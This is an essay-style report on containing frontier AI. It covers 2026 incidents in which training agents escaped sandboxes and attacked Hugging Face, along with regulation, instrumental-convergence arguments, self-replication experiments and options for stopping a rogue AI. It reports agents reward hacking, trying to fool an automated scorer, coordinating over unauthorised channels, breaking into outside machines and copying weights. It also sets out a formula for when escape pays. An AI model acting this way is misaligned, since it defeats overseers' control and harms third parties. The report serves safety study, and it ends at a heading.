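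OpenAI's summer pause in training lasted two weeks. In October the company went further and announced that frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). Agents in its training runs had first reached the internet without permission nearly five months earlier.

These measures count against the view that competition makes isolation impossible. Anthropic also disclosed incidents that its victims had not noticed, which is hard to explain by self-interest alone. However, companies adopted most of the strictest measures only after an escape or an attack, and they can reverse them at any time. Learning from failures is a reasonable way to improve the containment of today's agents, but it would not work for a superintelligence if the first failure were irreversible. Anthropic distinguishes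 between restraint within a company and restraint across the industry, and wants a verifiable system, coordinated with governments, for industry-wide restraint.

### What the law requires

California's and New York's laws focus on disclosure and don't require developers to keep their models isolated. Both set the threshold for a catastrophic risk at 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours and is due to take effect in January 2027.

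SB 53 also covers some smaller events. Developers must report a loss of control that kills or injures anyone. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception materially raises the risk of a catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. As far as anyone knows, the escapes of 2026 injured nobody, so a company could reasonably conclude that it did not have to report them. Anyone who wanted details had to ask for them, as Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) did in August, when it wrote to Meta to ask which isolation standards applied to Irregular's tests and whether the testers had followed them.

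The EU's AI Act goes further, requiring the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, secure their models and report serious incidents. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect such models, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

It is disputed whether any of this applies to the escapes, because the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that the exemption covers the 2026 tests. The argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale when it took part in the July attack. The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, though the Act's definition of such testing fits a planned trial better than a simulation left connected by mistake. By mid-October the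 Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

If the lawyers are right, the Act regulates models on sale but has a gap in its coverage of the more capable models that developers are still testing. That gap would matter most for a superintelligence, which could escape before its developers put it on sale.

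### How biology and nuclear power do it

Laboratories that study dangerous microbes have worked under stricter rules for decades. They use four biosafety levels, depending on the microbe and the work. At the highest level, researchers handle viruses such as Ebola in sealed cabinets or while wearing sealed suits with their own air supply, and the laboratory treats its air and waste before releasing them. Nuclear regulators license each power plant, and in the United States they station inspectors there permanently.

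American rules in both fields also require operators to report a failed barrier even if nobody is harmed. A laboratory that works with the most dangerous microbes must immediately report any release beyond its primary barriers, and a nuclear plant has eight hours to report that a main safety barrier has seriously degraded. A similar rule for AI would have made Irregular's open connection reportable as soon as anyone found it. Regulators could then have warned other developers before their models caused any damage.

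AI models are harder to grade by danger than microbes, because biologists usually know roughly how dangerous a microbe is before they choose a laboratory for it, whereas developers test a new model partly to find out what it can do. OpenAI now applies its strictest safeguards to Astra, a model that it thinks may have critical hacking ability, but it needed preliminary evidence to reach that judgment. The cautious solution is to start every new model at the strictest level and relax the limits later. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also acknowledges that it is hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unexpected complexity.

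Grading and inspecting laboratories has not prevented every leak. In 2004, researchers at a virology institute in Beijing worked with SARS virus outside its high-containment laboratory because they believed they had killed it, but some had survived. At least two people at the institute caught the disease, and the mother of one of them died. In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a licensed, inspected site at Pirbright in England and infected nearby farms. It probably got out through leaking drains. The organisations at the site knew the drains needed work but had disagreed about paying for it.

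Inspectors can give way to commercial pressure too. In late 2001, the US nuclear regulator drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio by the end of the year for an inspection, but then let the owner keep running it until February. Workers later found that acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The regulator's inspector general concluded that the cost to the owner had been a major reason for the delay.

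The untested assumptions, unfunded repairs and postponed checks in these cases closely resemble the lapses at AI companies. Licensing and inspection probably made such lapses rarer, so AI developers have good reason to adopt both. But the same lapse is more likely to lead to an escape with an AI, because an AI might search for a way out, while a virus or a reactor's control software does not.

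## Why a confined system would try to leave

A confined AI has a reason to leave if it could pursue one of its goals better outside. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) that almost any advanced AI would have such a reason. He predicted that these systems would protect themselves, guard their goals against change, acquire resources and improve their own design. He called these tendencies drives, meaning that they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

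Omohundro's favourite example is a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. It can't play while it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even though nobody gave it a wish to live. On his website, Self-Aware Systems, he adds that a robot that learned about the internet would have a reason to break into other computers and use them to improve its chess. It might also copy itself so that the copies could play too. So a harmless goal would give it a motive to escape, and even to self-exfiltrate.

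### The same means for many ends

An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues for the sake of something else, as people file tax returns to stay out of trouble. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that some instrumental goals make success more likely for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He called this instrumental convergence. He also argued that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If both claims are right, people can't assume that a superintelligence will have benign aims, but they can predict some of what it will do without knowing its aims.

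Bostrom argues that an agent has reason to preserve itself, even without any fear of death, if its goal concerns the future and it can do more for that goal by continuing to exist. He thought software agents might care little about any one copy of themselves, because they can make duplicates. They would have more reason to protect their goals, since any successor with the same goals would keep pursuing them.

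For a confined AI, the argument comes down to a comparison. Let a be its chance of completing its task inside the cage, b its chance outside, and d the chance that someone catches it on the way out, which would mean failure. Leaving improves its chances if

(1 − d) × b > a.

Suppose a confined AI cares only about completing its task. Its chance of success is a if it stays and b if it gets out, and d is the chance that it is caught leaving. Leaving therefore gives it a (1 − d) × b chance of success. If a is 90%, b is 95% and d is 20%, that chance is 76%, so the AI does better to stay. If the task is impossible inside, a is zero, and leaving is the better choice even if d is 90% and b is 1%, because the AI still has a 0.1% chance of success. These figures are invented, but they show that an AI can have a reason to leave without valuing freedom at all. Developers might counteract that reason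 by having the AI give some weight, k, to staying within its limits, so that it leaves only if (1 − d) × b − k is greater than a. In the example of the impossible task, a k of just over 0.001 would keep it inside.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, considered the earlier arguments "primarily philosophical" and built a mathematical model. In the model, the universe is made up of regions that contain resources. An agent that doesn't care what happens in a region will usually take the resources there and use them elsewhere, unless taking them would use up more than they are worth.

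### Whether someone has to build the drives in

The best-known critic of this argument is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American article, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to survive and dominate. Humans have that drive because evolution favoured it, but AI did not evolve, so in their view it would have a survival instinct only if its designers gave it one. In an online debate that year, LeCun added that only very foolish designers would give a powerful machine a simple objective and no safeguards.

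The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that a robot sent to fetch coffee can't fetch it if it is dead. He is right that a goal can give a machine a reason to preserve itself even if it has no instinct to. Tests of current models offer some evidence of this. Futurism reported that models tested by Palisade Research resisted shutdown even when the researchers made clear that only the models' computer environment would be turned off. The researchers suspected that training had taught the models to put finishing a task ahead of following instructions. But LeCun's point about safeguards still holds, and it fits Omohundro's definition of a drive as something that designers can counteract. The remaining dispute is whether designers will counteract these drives in every case that matters.

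Russell proposed a way to do it in Scientific American. The machine's only purpose would be to serve human values, but it would start out uncertain what those values are and learn about them from people's choices. Suppose the machine estimates that an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to people and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average. If the machine first lets a person who knows whether the action is good decide whether to switch it off, the bad outcome becomes 0 and the average rises to 6. The machine therefore gains by not disabling the switch, and by the same reasoning it would let its operators decide whether it leaves confinement. However, the gain disappears once the machine is certain what people want, and it shrinks if people often judge wrongly.

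### Open-ended aims

Philosophers have objected that the argument assumes an agent with an open-ended aim, such as playing as much good chess as possible. An AI that has to translate a page by noon gains little from a second data centre and nothing from running past noon. A language model may not have a stable final goal. Defenders reply that an agent with a limited task could still seek unlimited resources if it wants to be as certain as possible of success, since it could always check the translation once more. This reply holds for an agent that maximises its chances of success, but not for one that stops when the result is good enough.

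In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test the thesis. He asked what a rational agent would tend to choose if its desires were selected at random. He found a bias towards preserving its desires, leaving less to chance and keeping more choices open, but no bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list. Gallow concluded that this only weakly supports Bostrom's fear of catastrophe. The bias towards keeping choices open still matters for containment, because the outside world usually offers more choices than confinement does, but it far from guarantees that any particular AI will try to leave.

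Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, disputes Omohundro's claim that AIs will have a drive to improve themselves. An AI that builds a more capable version of itself runs the same risk its developers did, that the new version may not share its aims. Whether it goes ahead depends on the order in which AIs acquire three abilities: improving themselves, recognising this risk, and solving it. Salib thinks the safer orders are much more likely. If so, a confined AI may not want outside computing power to build a successor, though it could still want that power for its current task.

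### Impossible tasks and rewarded shortcuts

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face gave researchers an unusually large record of why AI agents leave their sandboxes. OpenAI identifies four patterns behind it: reward hacking, persistence on impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another.

Training had rewarded similar behaviour. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw that gave it access to the original, copied the original into its answer and was rewarded. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time but had no tool for doing so. It discovered that its browser had full control of the machine, used that control to change the time, and was also rewarded. Each reward made such probing more likely, and OpenAI found that probing increased during a training run that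 contributed to the main model in the attack.

The agents also rarely gave up. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 tasks, 22% of the total, made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. The comparison above predicts this when a is close to zero. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to find and use the board.

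OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication grew out of legitimate training, in which models learned to work together through an official tool. In rare cases during training, agents improvised their own channels, and rewards reinforced this too. Once agents could read each other's messages, they took on each other's aims. One agent acknowledged in its reasoning that the attack was outside its task, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

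### What they wanted from Hugging Face

Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of setting up the main message board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the published paper about the test and believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They mainly hoped to find out at Hugging Face how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

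The investigators had AI agents sort the reasons 100 attackers gave in their reasoning during the hour when most agents joined. An attacker could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Attackers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
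| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60 of them, the main motive was to understand the scorer, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or records. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check this sorting carefully, so the numbers are uncertain. OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, so the attack could not have improved the scores.

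The 66 agents that wanted infrastructure or credentials fit Omohundro's prediction about resources well. Many had no definite plan for using them and just expected them to be useful to the group. The agents' behavior fits a survival drive much less well. One agent with a very large budget left agreed to end its own run for an experiment, after reasoning that its prospects were already close to zero. This fits better with Bostrom's view that software agents may put little value on a particular copy. The agents also focused on fooling the automatic grader rather than people, which makes sense if they cared about the score and not about staying free.

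### Editing the evidence

A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, so Anthropic ran experiments to test them. In September 2026 it published an analysis of the cases in which Claude had attacked real systems from a test environment mistakenly left online. Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded a malicious software package, repeatedly said it was in a simulation. If that belief explained its behaviour, evidence that the internet was real should have stopped it.

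Anthropic used resampling, in which researchers rerun a model many times from a chosen point in the record, change the evidence it sees, and compare what it does. When they added signs of a real system just before Mythos 5 committed to the upload, the share of runs in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it went ahead with the upload in about 45% of runs either way. Only an explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet stopped it from using the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of runs.

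An instruction to stay within the task's scope worked well only when it was recent. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of runs when the instruction was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since. Anthropic suspects that a model's recent activity gives it a kind of momentum.

Claude Opus 4.7 responded to different evidence. It already knew its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. It acted against the company in about 69% of unedited runs. The rate fell to 23% when researchers added a notice forbidding access, and to zero when the operator directly forbade it.

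In these experiments, the edited runs begin after the model has already taken many actions, so some of the bad behaviour may come from the earlier part of the record. Another Claude model also had to invent the outside systems' replies. The comparisons between versions are more reliable than the percentages.

The clearest evidence against a desire to escape comes from models that quit their tasks or tried to. An internal research model attacked outside systems after its assigned target shut down. When researchers reran the episode and told the model it could end a broken task without penalty, it gave up every time within four turns of discovering that the target was gone. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task in the original incident, but the command did not work. It tried seven more times, and in the meantime broke into someone else's machine.

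### Re-creating the incidents

Anthropic also built simulated versions of the incidents to compare models. One was a hacking exercise that could not be solved within the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or planting malicious code, in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models did so in about 30%. A separate test used ordinary programming work that a model could not finish without crossing its sandbox boundary.

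| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to cross the sandbox boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the AI running the hacking exercise tries to provoke bad behaviour. The models' rankings also differ between the two tests, so neither test measures a general tendency to escape.

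A third simulation copied parts of the attack on Hugging Face. None of the released models Anthropic tested carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flawed tasks did so in 38% of runs. The standard Opus 4.8 never attacked, so this result is better evidence about causes than the July record. Training that rewards cheating can evidently make a model more likely to break out.

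Developers can also reward models for accepting failure, as Anthropic had done with tasks it made impossible. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with such tasks and one without, and released the one without, partly because employees found it much more usable. The company now thinks leaving the tasks out was a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on more of these tasks was less prone to explain away inconvenient evidence.

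### Models that suspect a test

The 0% result for Mythos 5.1 is reassuring only if the model would behave the same way outside a test. Anthropic warns that more capable models may recognise evaluations and behave better during them.

Suppose that in 960 of 1,000 runs, a model wrote that it suspected it was being tested. Only the other 40 would show how it behaves when it doesn't state that suspicion. Even if it never tried to escape in those 40, its true rate of escape attempts in such runs could be as high as about 7%. It might also suspect a test without writing this down.

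Suspicion that a situation is fake can also make a model behave worse. In Anthropic's hacking exercise, whenever the model took a severely harmful action, it thought that something about the situation was fake. Training may encourage this, because many training tasks really are simulations. In one, Mythos 5 bought a ticket with a colleague's credit card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway. A model that rarely escapes in tests could therefore behave worse outside them, and one that often escapes could be reckless only in simulations. A superintelligence would presumably be much better at telling tests from real situations, so its test results would be even weaker evidence.

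### What the cases mean for the convergence argument

Investigators found no sign in any of these cases that an AI wanted freedom for its own sake. The agents left because their task was, or seemed, easier outside. This supports the core of the convergence argument. The July agents, for example, sought network access, passwords and other people's computers, although they only had to retrieve a hidden string of text. These cases also count against LeCun's claim that such behaviour appears only if designers build it in, at least if he means deliberately.

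However, OpenAI had accidentally rewarded similar behaviour, so the July agents may have been repeating a habit rather than working out that access would help them. Better training can remove a habit, but a superintelligence that can reason well about its task could work out the advantages of leaving again whenever leaving would actually help.

The evidence weakens the stronger claim that any sufficiently intelligent AI will try to get out. Models given the same exercise behaved very differently, and Mythos 5.1, the most capable model in Anthropic's comparison, never tried to cross the sandbox boundary. What a model learned in training seems to have mattered more than how capable it was. But these models all worked on short, limited tasks, so the results provide little evidence about how an AI with goals years into the future would behave.

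Operators can weaken the motive to leave by giving an AI tasks it can solve and an honest way to give up. This works well for tests, which people can redesign, but less well for the problems they would most want a superintelligence to solve, such as curing a disease, because more computers, data and access to laboratories would help it solve them.

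## Whether an escaped system could survive and be stopped

An AI that breaks into outside computers still depends on its operators if they have the only copy of its weights, as OpenAI apparently did during the attack on Hugging Face. To keep running after its operators shut it down, an AI needs a copy of its weights somewhere else and hardware to run them on. It also needs money or stolen access to keep that hardware, and it has to stay hidden from anyone who would take the hardware away.

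### What a copy needs

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) notes in its definition of self-replication that a working copy needs the model's weights, a program that carries out the model's commands, and the software to run both. The software is mostly free to download. The weights are harder to copy because they are so large. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the best freely downloadable models at about one terabyte. A model with a trillion weights is that size if each weight takes up one byte, whereas the earlier two-terabyte example assumes two bytes per weight.

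An H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a terabyte of weights needs at least 13 of them, linked by fast cables. Newer chips hold more, and Barnett writes that a few chips are enough to run a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train. Smaller models need much less memory. The table's rental prices for the two Qwen models come from *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). The price for the largest model is an estimate that uses the same price per H100.

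| Model | Chips needed | Rent per hour | Rent per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, 27 billion weights | 1 A100 | $1–2 | $9,000–18,000 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, 122 billion weights | 2 H100s | $5–8 | $44,000–70,000 |
| A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each | at least 13 H100s | $33–52 | $285,000–456,000 |

An escaped AI would have to earn this rent or steal the computing power. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), a METR paper, mentions freelance work and cybercrime as ways to earn it. Theft is cheaper. The experimental worm that Guan and colleagues built runs its model on the machines it infects, so each new infection costs the attacker nothing. But the owner of an infected machine may notice and clean it, while a provider that is being paid has less reason to look.

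A model's size also affects how hard its copies are to find. A thousand copies of the trillion-weight model would need 13,000 H100s, which draw about nine megawatts before cooling. A thousand copies of the 27-billion-weight model would need only one chip each and could be spread across a thousand buildings. An AI could also split a large model across many ordinary machines, but this would slow the model down, because the machines would have to exchange intermediate results for every fragment of text, and most internet connections are far slower than the cables in a data centre.

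An AI that couldn't take its own weights might leave a weaker model running in its place, as Claude did when it installed copies of Qwen in Palisade's test. The weaker model would be less dangerous, but it could still carry out the original's instructions. The AI could also hide on its developer's own hardware, which already holds the weights. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports that AI agents in use at several companies may well have been able to set up a small "rogue deployment" there (a group of agents running without people's knowledge), and had reasons to do so. Once the company found out, it could still end the deployment by switching off its machines.

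### What the tests have found

RepliBench, the UK AI Security Institute's 2025 test, breaks self-replication into 20 groups of tasks. They cover obtaining money and computing power, getting hold of the model's weights, installing a copy on new computers and keeping it there. In one task, the model must pass a financial service's identity checks. The institute's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 groups. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models from 2025 succeeded more than 60% of the time.

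Models did best at the early stages and struggled to install copies and keep access to them. The tasks were simplified, and the institute thought models were unlikely to succeed in the real world, where they would have to complete every stage in sequence without anyone noticing. If a model had a 60% chance at each of four independent stages, it would complete all four only 13% of the time.

The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026) called the evidence on autonomous replication conflicting. It compared RepliBench with a 2025 study by Pan and colleagues, in which a Qwen model copied itself in 70% of attempts when it already had access to the new machine. Neither study showed an AI sustaining itself through a realistic series of obstacles.

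Palisade's May 2026 test combined the break-in and the copying into one task. Success rates rose quickly between generations of models. Excluding runs in which the model refused, Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, produced a working copy of Qwen in 6% of attempts, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, did so in 81%. OpenAI's models went from 0% with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4. Qwen3.6-27B, copying its own weights, also reached 33%, while an older Qwen model more than four times its size reached 19%.

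The researchers then tested whether a copy could make further copies. They started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada with a single prompt. It copied itself to the United States, from there to Finland and from there to India, breaking into a different machine each time. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened. But such chains usually failed. In separate tests, the larger Qwen model succeeded in 19% of attempts at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. The chance of completing all three on the first try would be about one in a thousand, although a copy outside the tests could try again.

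Air and colleagues made the targets easy. Each had one simple flaw and no further defences, stored a password where an intruder could find it, and had enough graphics memory to run the model. They also told the agents where to find the target. On the real internet, few machines have suitable chips, and Air and colleagues think the main obstacle is probably finding ones that are also vulnerable.

That obstacle would matter less if AI could run on cheap household devices. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, report experiments at Anthropic with devices such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes. A model with nine billion weights got an AI running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried. Models with up to 30 billion weights could complete many of the steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2,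 a larger model, completed the whole process in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman estimated in October that small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate.

These tests, too, were far from a real outbreak. Anthropic had removed some security steps, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). Critics quoted in The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) object that the experiments do not show self-replication, because the model in control ran elsewhere. This is a strong reason not to call the result a replicator, but a weaker reason to dismiss the forecast, which is about models that don't exist yet.

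All these tests measure whether a model can replicate when someone asks it to. The UK AI Security Institute had seen no model try to replicate without being asked. Air and colleagues cite one case that comes closer. Researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Given the opportunity, the model tried to copy its weights out in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition.

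### How a population would grow

In 2024 METR described a "rogue replication" threat model, in which AI agents acquire computing power, run more copies of themselves on it and adapt when people try to shut them down. In a 2023 paper, METR had already considered what an AI might accomplish with years of running time and "thousands or millions of copies". The copies could spend money to multiply, improve their own software and possibly train more advanced successors. METR did not predict that an AI population would reach those numbers.

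A population of AI copies grows if each copy makes, on average, more than one other copy before somebody removes it. Suppose each copy tries to replicate once an hour, which fits the 30 to 60 minutes Palisade measured, and 6% of attempts succeed. Each copy then makes 1.44 new copies a day, and defenders have to remove the average copy within 17 hours to stop the growth. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. If removing a copy took that long, the population would grow if more than one attempt in 240 succeeded.

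Today's success rate on the open internet may well be below one in 240, because most machines an AI could reach have no suitable chip. If it were one in 1,000, defenders who removed each copy after ten days would slowly reduce the number of copies. Better security on a fairly small number of powerful servers could therefore stop an outbreak of large models. It would do little against models that ran on television boxes, whose owners rarely check them for intruders. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of such copies to double over a period of days. If it doubled every three days, one copy would become about 1,000 in a month and a million in two months, unless it ran out of devices first.

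In a spin-off from *AI 2027*, published on the Alignment Forum, rogue AIs appear in mid-2026 and grow to about 100,000 by November. The scenario has already missed its date, as nobody has reported a rogue population of any size. Barnett points out that an AI could spread widely without being capable of large-scale harm, so even a large population would not necessarily be a catastrophe.

### Switching off what people can find

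If people know where every copy of an escaped AI is, they can stop it by ordinary means. The operator can stop the model, disconnect the machines or cut the power, including the backup generators. This also works if the AI has rented computers from a few cloud companies, as long as those companies cooperate and act at about the same time. If they act one after another, the AI may have time to move to other computers.

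Cutting power stops a model but leaves its weights on disk, so someone has to make sure that nobody starts it again. That can be difficult even for the developer, because training runs use many instances on different machines and save the weights at many points. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar danger with agents, where copies that an organisation believes it has shut down keep running as a "shadow population". Once these copies are spread across many owners' systems, no single party has the authority to stop them all.

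Tracking the location of AI chips would help people find copies of an escaped system that they don't know about. Barnett wants the next generation of AI chips to report their location securely and to stop working if they can't. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, which makes this practical for new hardware. Location alone doesn't show what a chip is running, so inspectors would also need to monitor its use. Older chips, smuggled chips and military sites would leave gaps in coverage.

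Tracking hardware would probably be enough to stop an escaped AI that needs a dozen or more of the best chips in one place, but it would fail against one that can run on a gaming computer, because there are too many gaming computers to watch.

### Three ways to act everywhere at once

In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers what the United States could do if local measures were no longer enough. He assumes that the AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens human survival or the US government. He looks only at options that might work globally, at short notice and without other countries' help.

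The most violent option is to explode nuclear warheads high above the ground. Each explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse that induces high voltages in wires and can destroy the electronics attached to them. The strongest pulse would put about 500 volts across an antenna one centimetre long. But each explosion produces a field above 75% of the maximum over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the contiguous United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. By the same arithmetic, covering all the world's land would take about 1,500.

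Nobody knows how many computers would survive an electromagnetic pulse. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the field tenfold, and data centres may be better shielded than most homes. Power grids are more vulnerable, so the attack might cut off the AI's electricity, but it would cut off people's too. Other nuclear states would see what looked like a first strike and might retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be a viable option. An AI with shielded machines or stored backups could even end up in a better position than the people fighting it.

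Shutting down the internet could stop copies of the AI from spreading and coordinating. The companies that run the internet's backbone could withdraw the routes that direct traffic. This would make nearly all of the internet unreachable, but most of these companies are probably outside the United States. It would be easier to shut down the root servers of DNS, the internet's directory of website names, because nine of the twelve organisations that run them are American. However, stored copies of the records would keep many names working for about a day, and an AI could use numerical addresses instead of names.

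Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder to get around, but the network has over 1,000 exchange points and over 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would disrupt most traffic without stopping it. Any of these shutdowns would also disrupt banking, emergency services, industry and the armed forces. Vermeer's main reservation is that a shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to find and delete every copy, and organise the search without the internet.

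Vermeer's third option is to send other AI against the rogue. "Digital vermin" would copy itself onto as many computers as possible and use up the processing power the rogue needs. A "hunter-killer" would look for the rogue's copies and delete them. Both would do less damage than a nuclear pulse or a shutdown, and Vermeer thinks they are relatively more likely to work, though still highly speculative. The hunter-killer might have whole data centres to run on, while the rogue would have to find computing power wherever it could. But limits strict enough to keep the hunter-killer under human control might also make it too weak to win.

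An AI sent to stop an escaped superintelligence would probably have to be nearly as capable as its target, and its makers would have to trust it to operate without containment. Developers who had such an AI would have solved much of the problem that containment was meant to give them time to solve. An AI built from the same model as the escaped system might also join it, as hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

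Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has already spread everywhere, and that governments should plan together beforehand and concentrate on prevention. He deliberately left out local measures that would work better before an AI spreads that far, so the paper is not evidence that every escaped AI would be impossible to stop. RAND has also rehearsed a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents in exercises described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025).

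### How long people have

An escaped AI can no longer be recalled once it has a working or restorable copy that nobody can find. Whether local measures are still enough depends on how soon that happens after an escape, which depends first on how long it takes to transfer the weights out. At one megabyte a second, a terabyte takes 11.6 days, slightly longer than OpenAI took to notice the attack in July 2026. Limiting outgoing data helps only if somebody is watching for a leak and can act before the transfer finishes.

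After escaping, a large model still has to find a cluster of powerful chips to run on, which gives defenders more time. Cloud companies could add to that time by agreeing in advance who may order a shutdown and by checking unfamiliar customers more carefully. Developers could record every place their weights are stored. Investigators would also need new methods. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) points out that the usual ways of profiling attackers assume human motives and speed. A copy of an AI produces signs, such as large file transfers and heavy use of graphics chips, but so does any legitimate AI business.

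Other developments leave less time to stop an escaped system. If a company publishes a model's weights, thousands of people may download them, and the company cannot recall them even on the first day. Models that need less hardware can run in more places, so they are harder to find. People may also hesitate to switch an AI off because businesses and public services depend on it, or because the alarm might be false. This delay helps the AI as much as an equally long delay in detecting it.

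Barnett warns that people may recognise the point of no return only after they have passed it. With a superintelligence, that point could come before the first alarm, because unlike July's agents, it could avoid doing anything suspicious until it had several copies in different countries. It would still need chips and electricity. If it needed as many chips as today's largest models, people tracking chips would have a fair chance of finding it. But it might be able to design a smaller version of itself, and nobody knows how small a dangerous version could be.

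## Whether an escaped superintelligence would gain military superiority

An AI that survived on rented or stolen computers would still have no soldiers, ships or missiles. To rule the world, it would need what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. The United States may have come close between 1945 and 1949, when no other country had nuclear weapons. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the AI policy researcher Govind Pimpale suggests a more practical test, which is whether the holder is able and willing to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while it continues to develop its own.

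Gaining military superiority is harder than causing a catastrophe. An engineered disease could kill most of humanity without leaving the AI in charge of anything, especially if the power stations it depended on stopped running.

### From a lead in intelligence to a lead in power

Bostrom thinks humans dominate other animals because a slightly wider set of mental abilities lets them pass on knowledge and build up technology over generations. He argues from this that an intellect far above the human level could accumulate knowledge faster, invent new technologies sooner and plan better than its opponents.

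An escaped superintelligence would also have to stay ahead long enough to use its lead. In six technology races that Bostrom examined, including those for the atomic bomb and for satellites, the second superpower followed the first by between one month and five years. Even a short gap could be enough. Suppose an AI takes nine months to go from human level to contributing more to its own improvement than people do, at which point progress speeds up, and three more months to become a superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead would then have a superintelligence three months before its closest rival's progress sped up.

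An AI with such a lead could use one skill to acquire others. Hacking would bring it money and computing power, and skill at AI research would let it improve at everything else. Bostrom expects it to hide its abilities while it prepares and to act openly only when it no longer needs secrecy.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, disputes the first step. Our ancestors' brains grew even more before humans appeared, without a comparable gain in power. Davis asks whether a superintelligence might be to people as an elephant is to a mouse. His objection shows that power does not rise in proportion to intelligence, but it gives little reason to expect that the next large increase in intelligence will bring no gain in power.

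An escaped AI also starts from a weaker position than the AI Bostrom imagined, which has no peers. The developer still has the original weights and far more chips to run them on. The developer can't safely use the original if it shares the escaped copy's aims, but a rival laboratory may have a different AI that is only a few months behind. The escaped copy would have to keep its lead with less hardware than its competitors.

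### Four routes to military power

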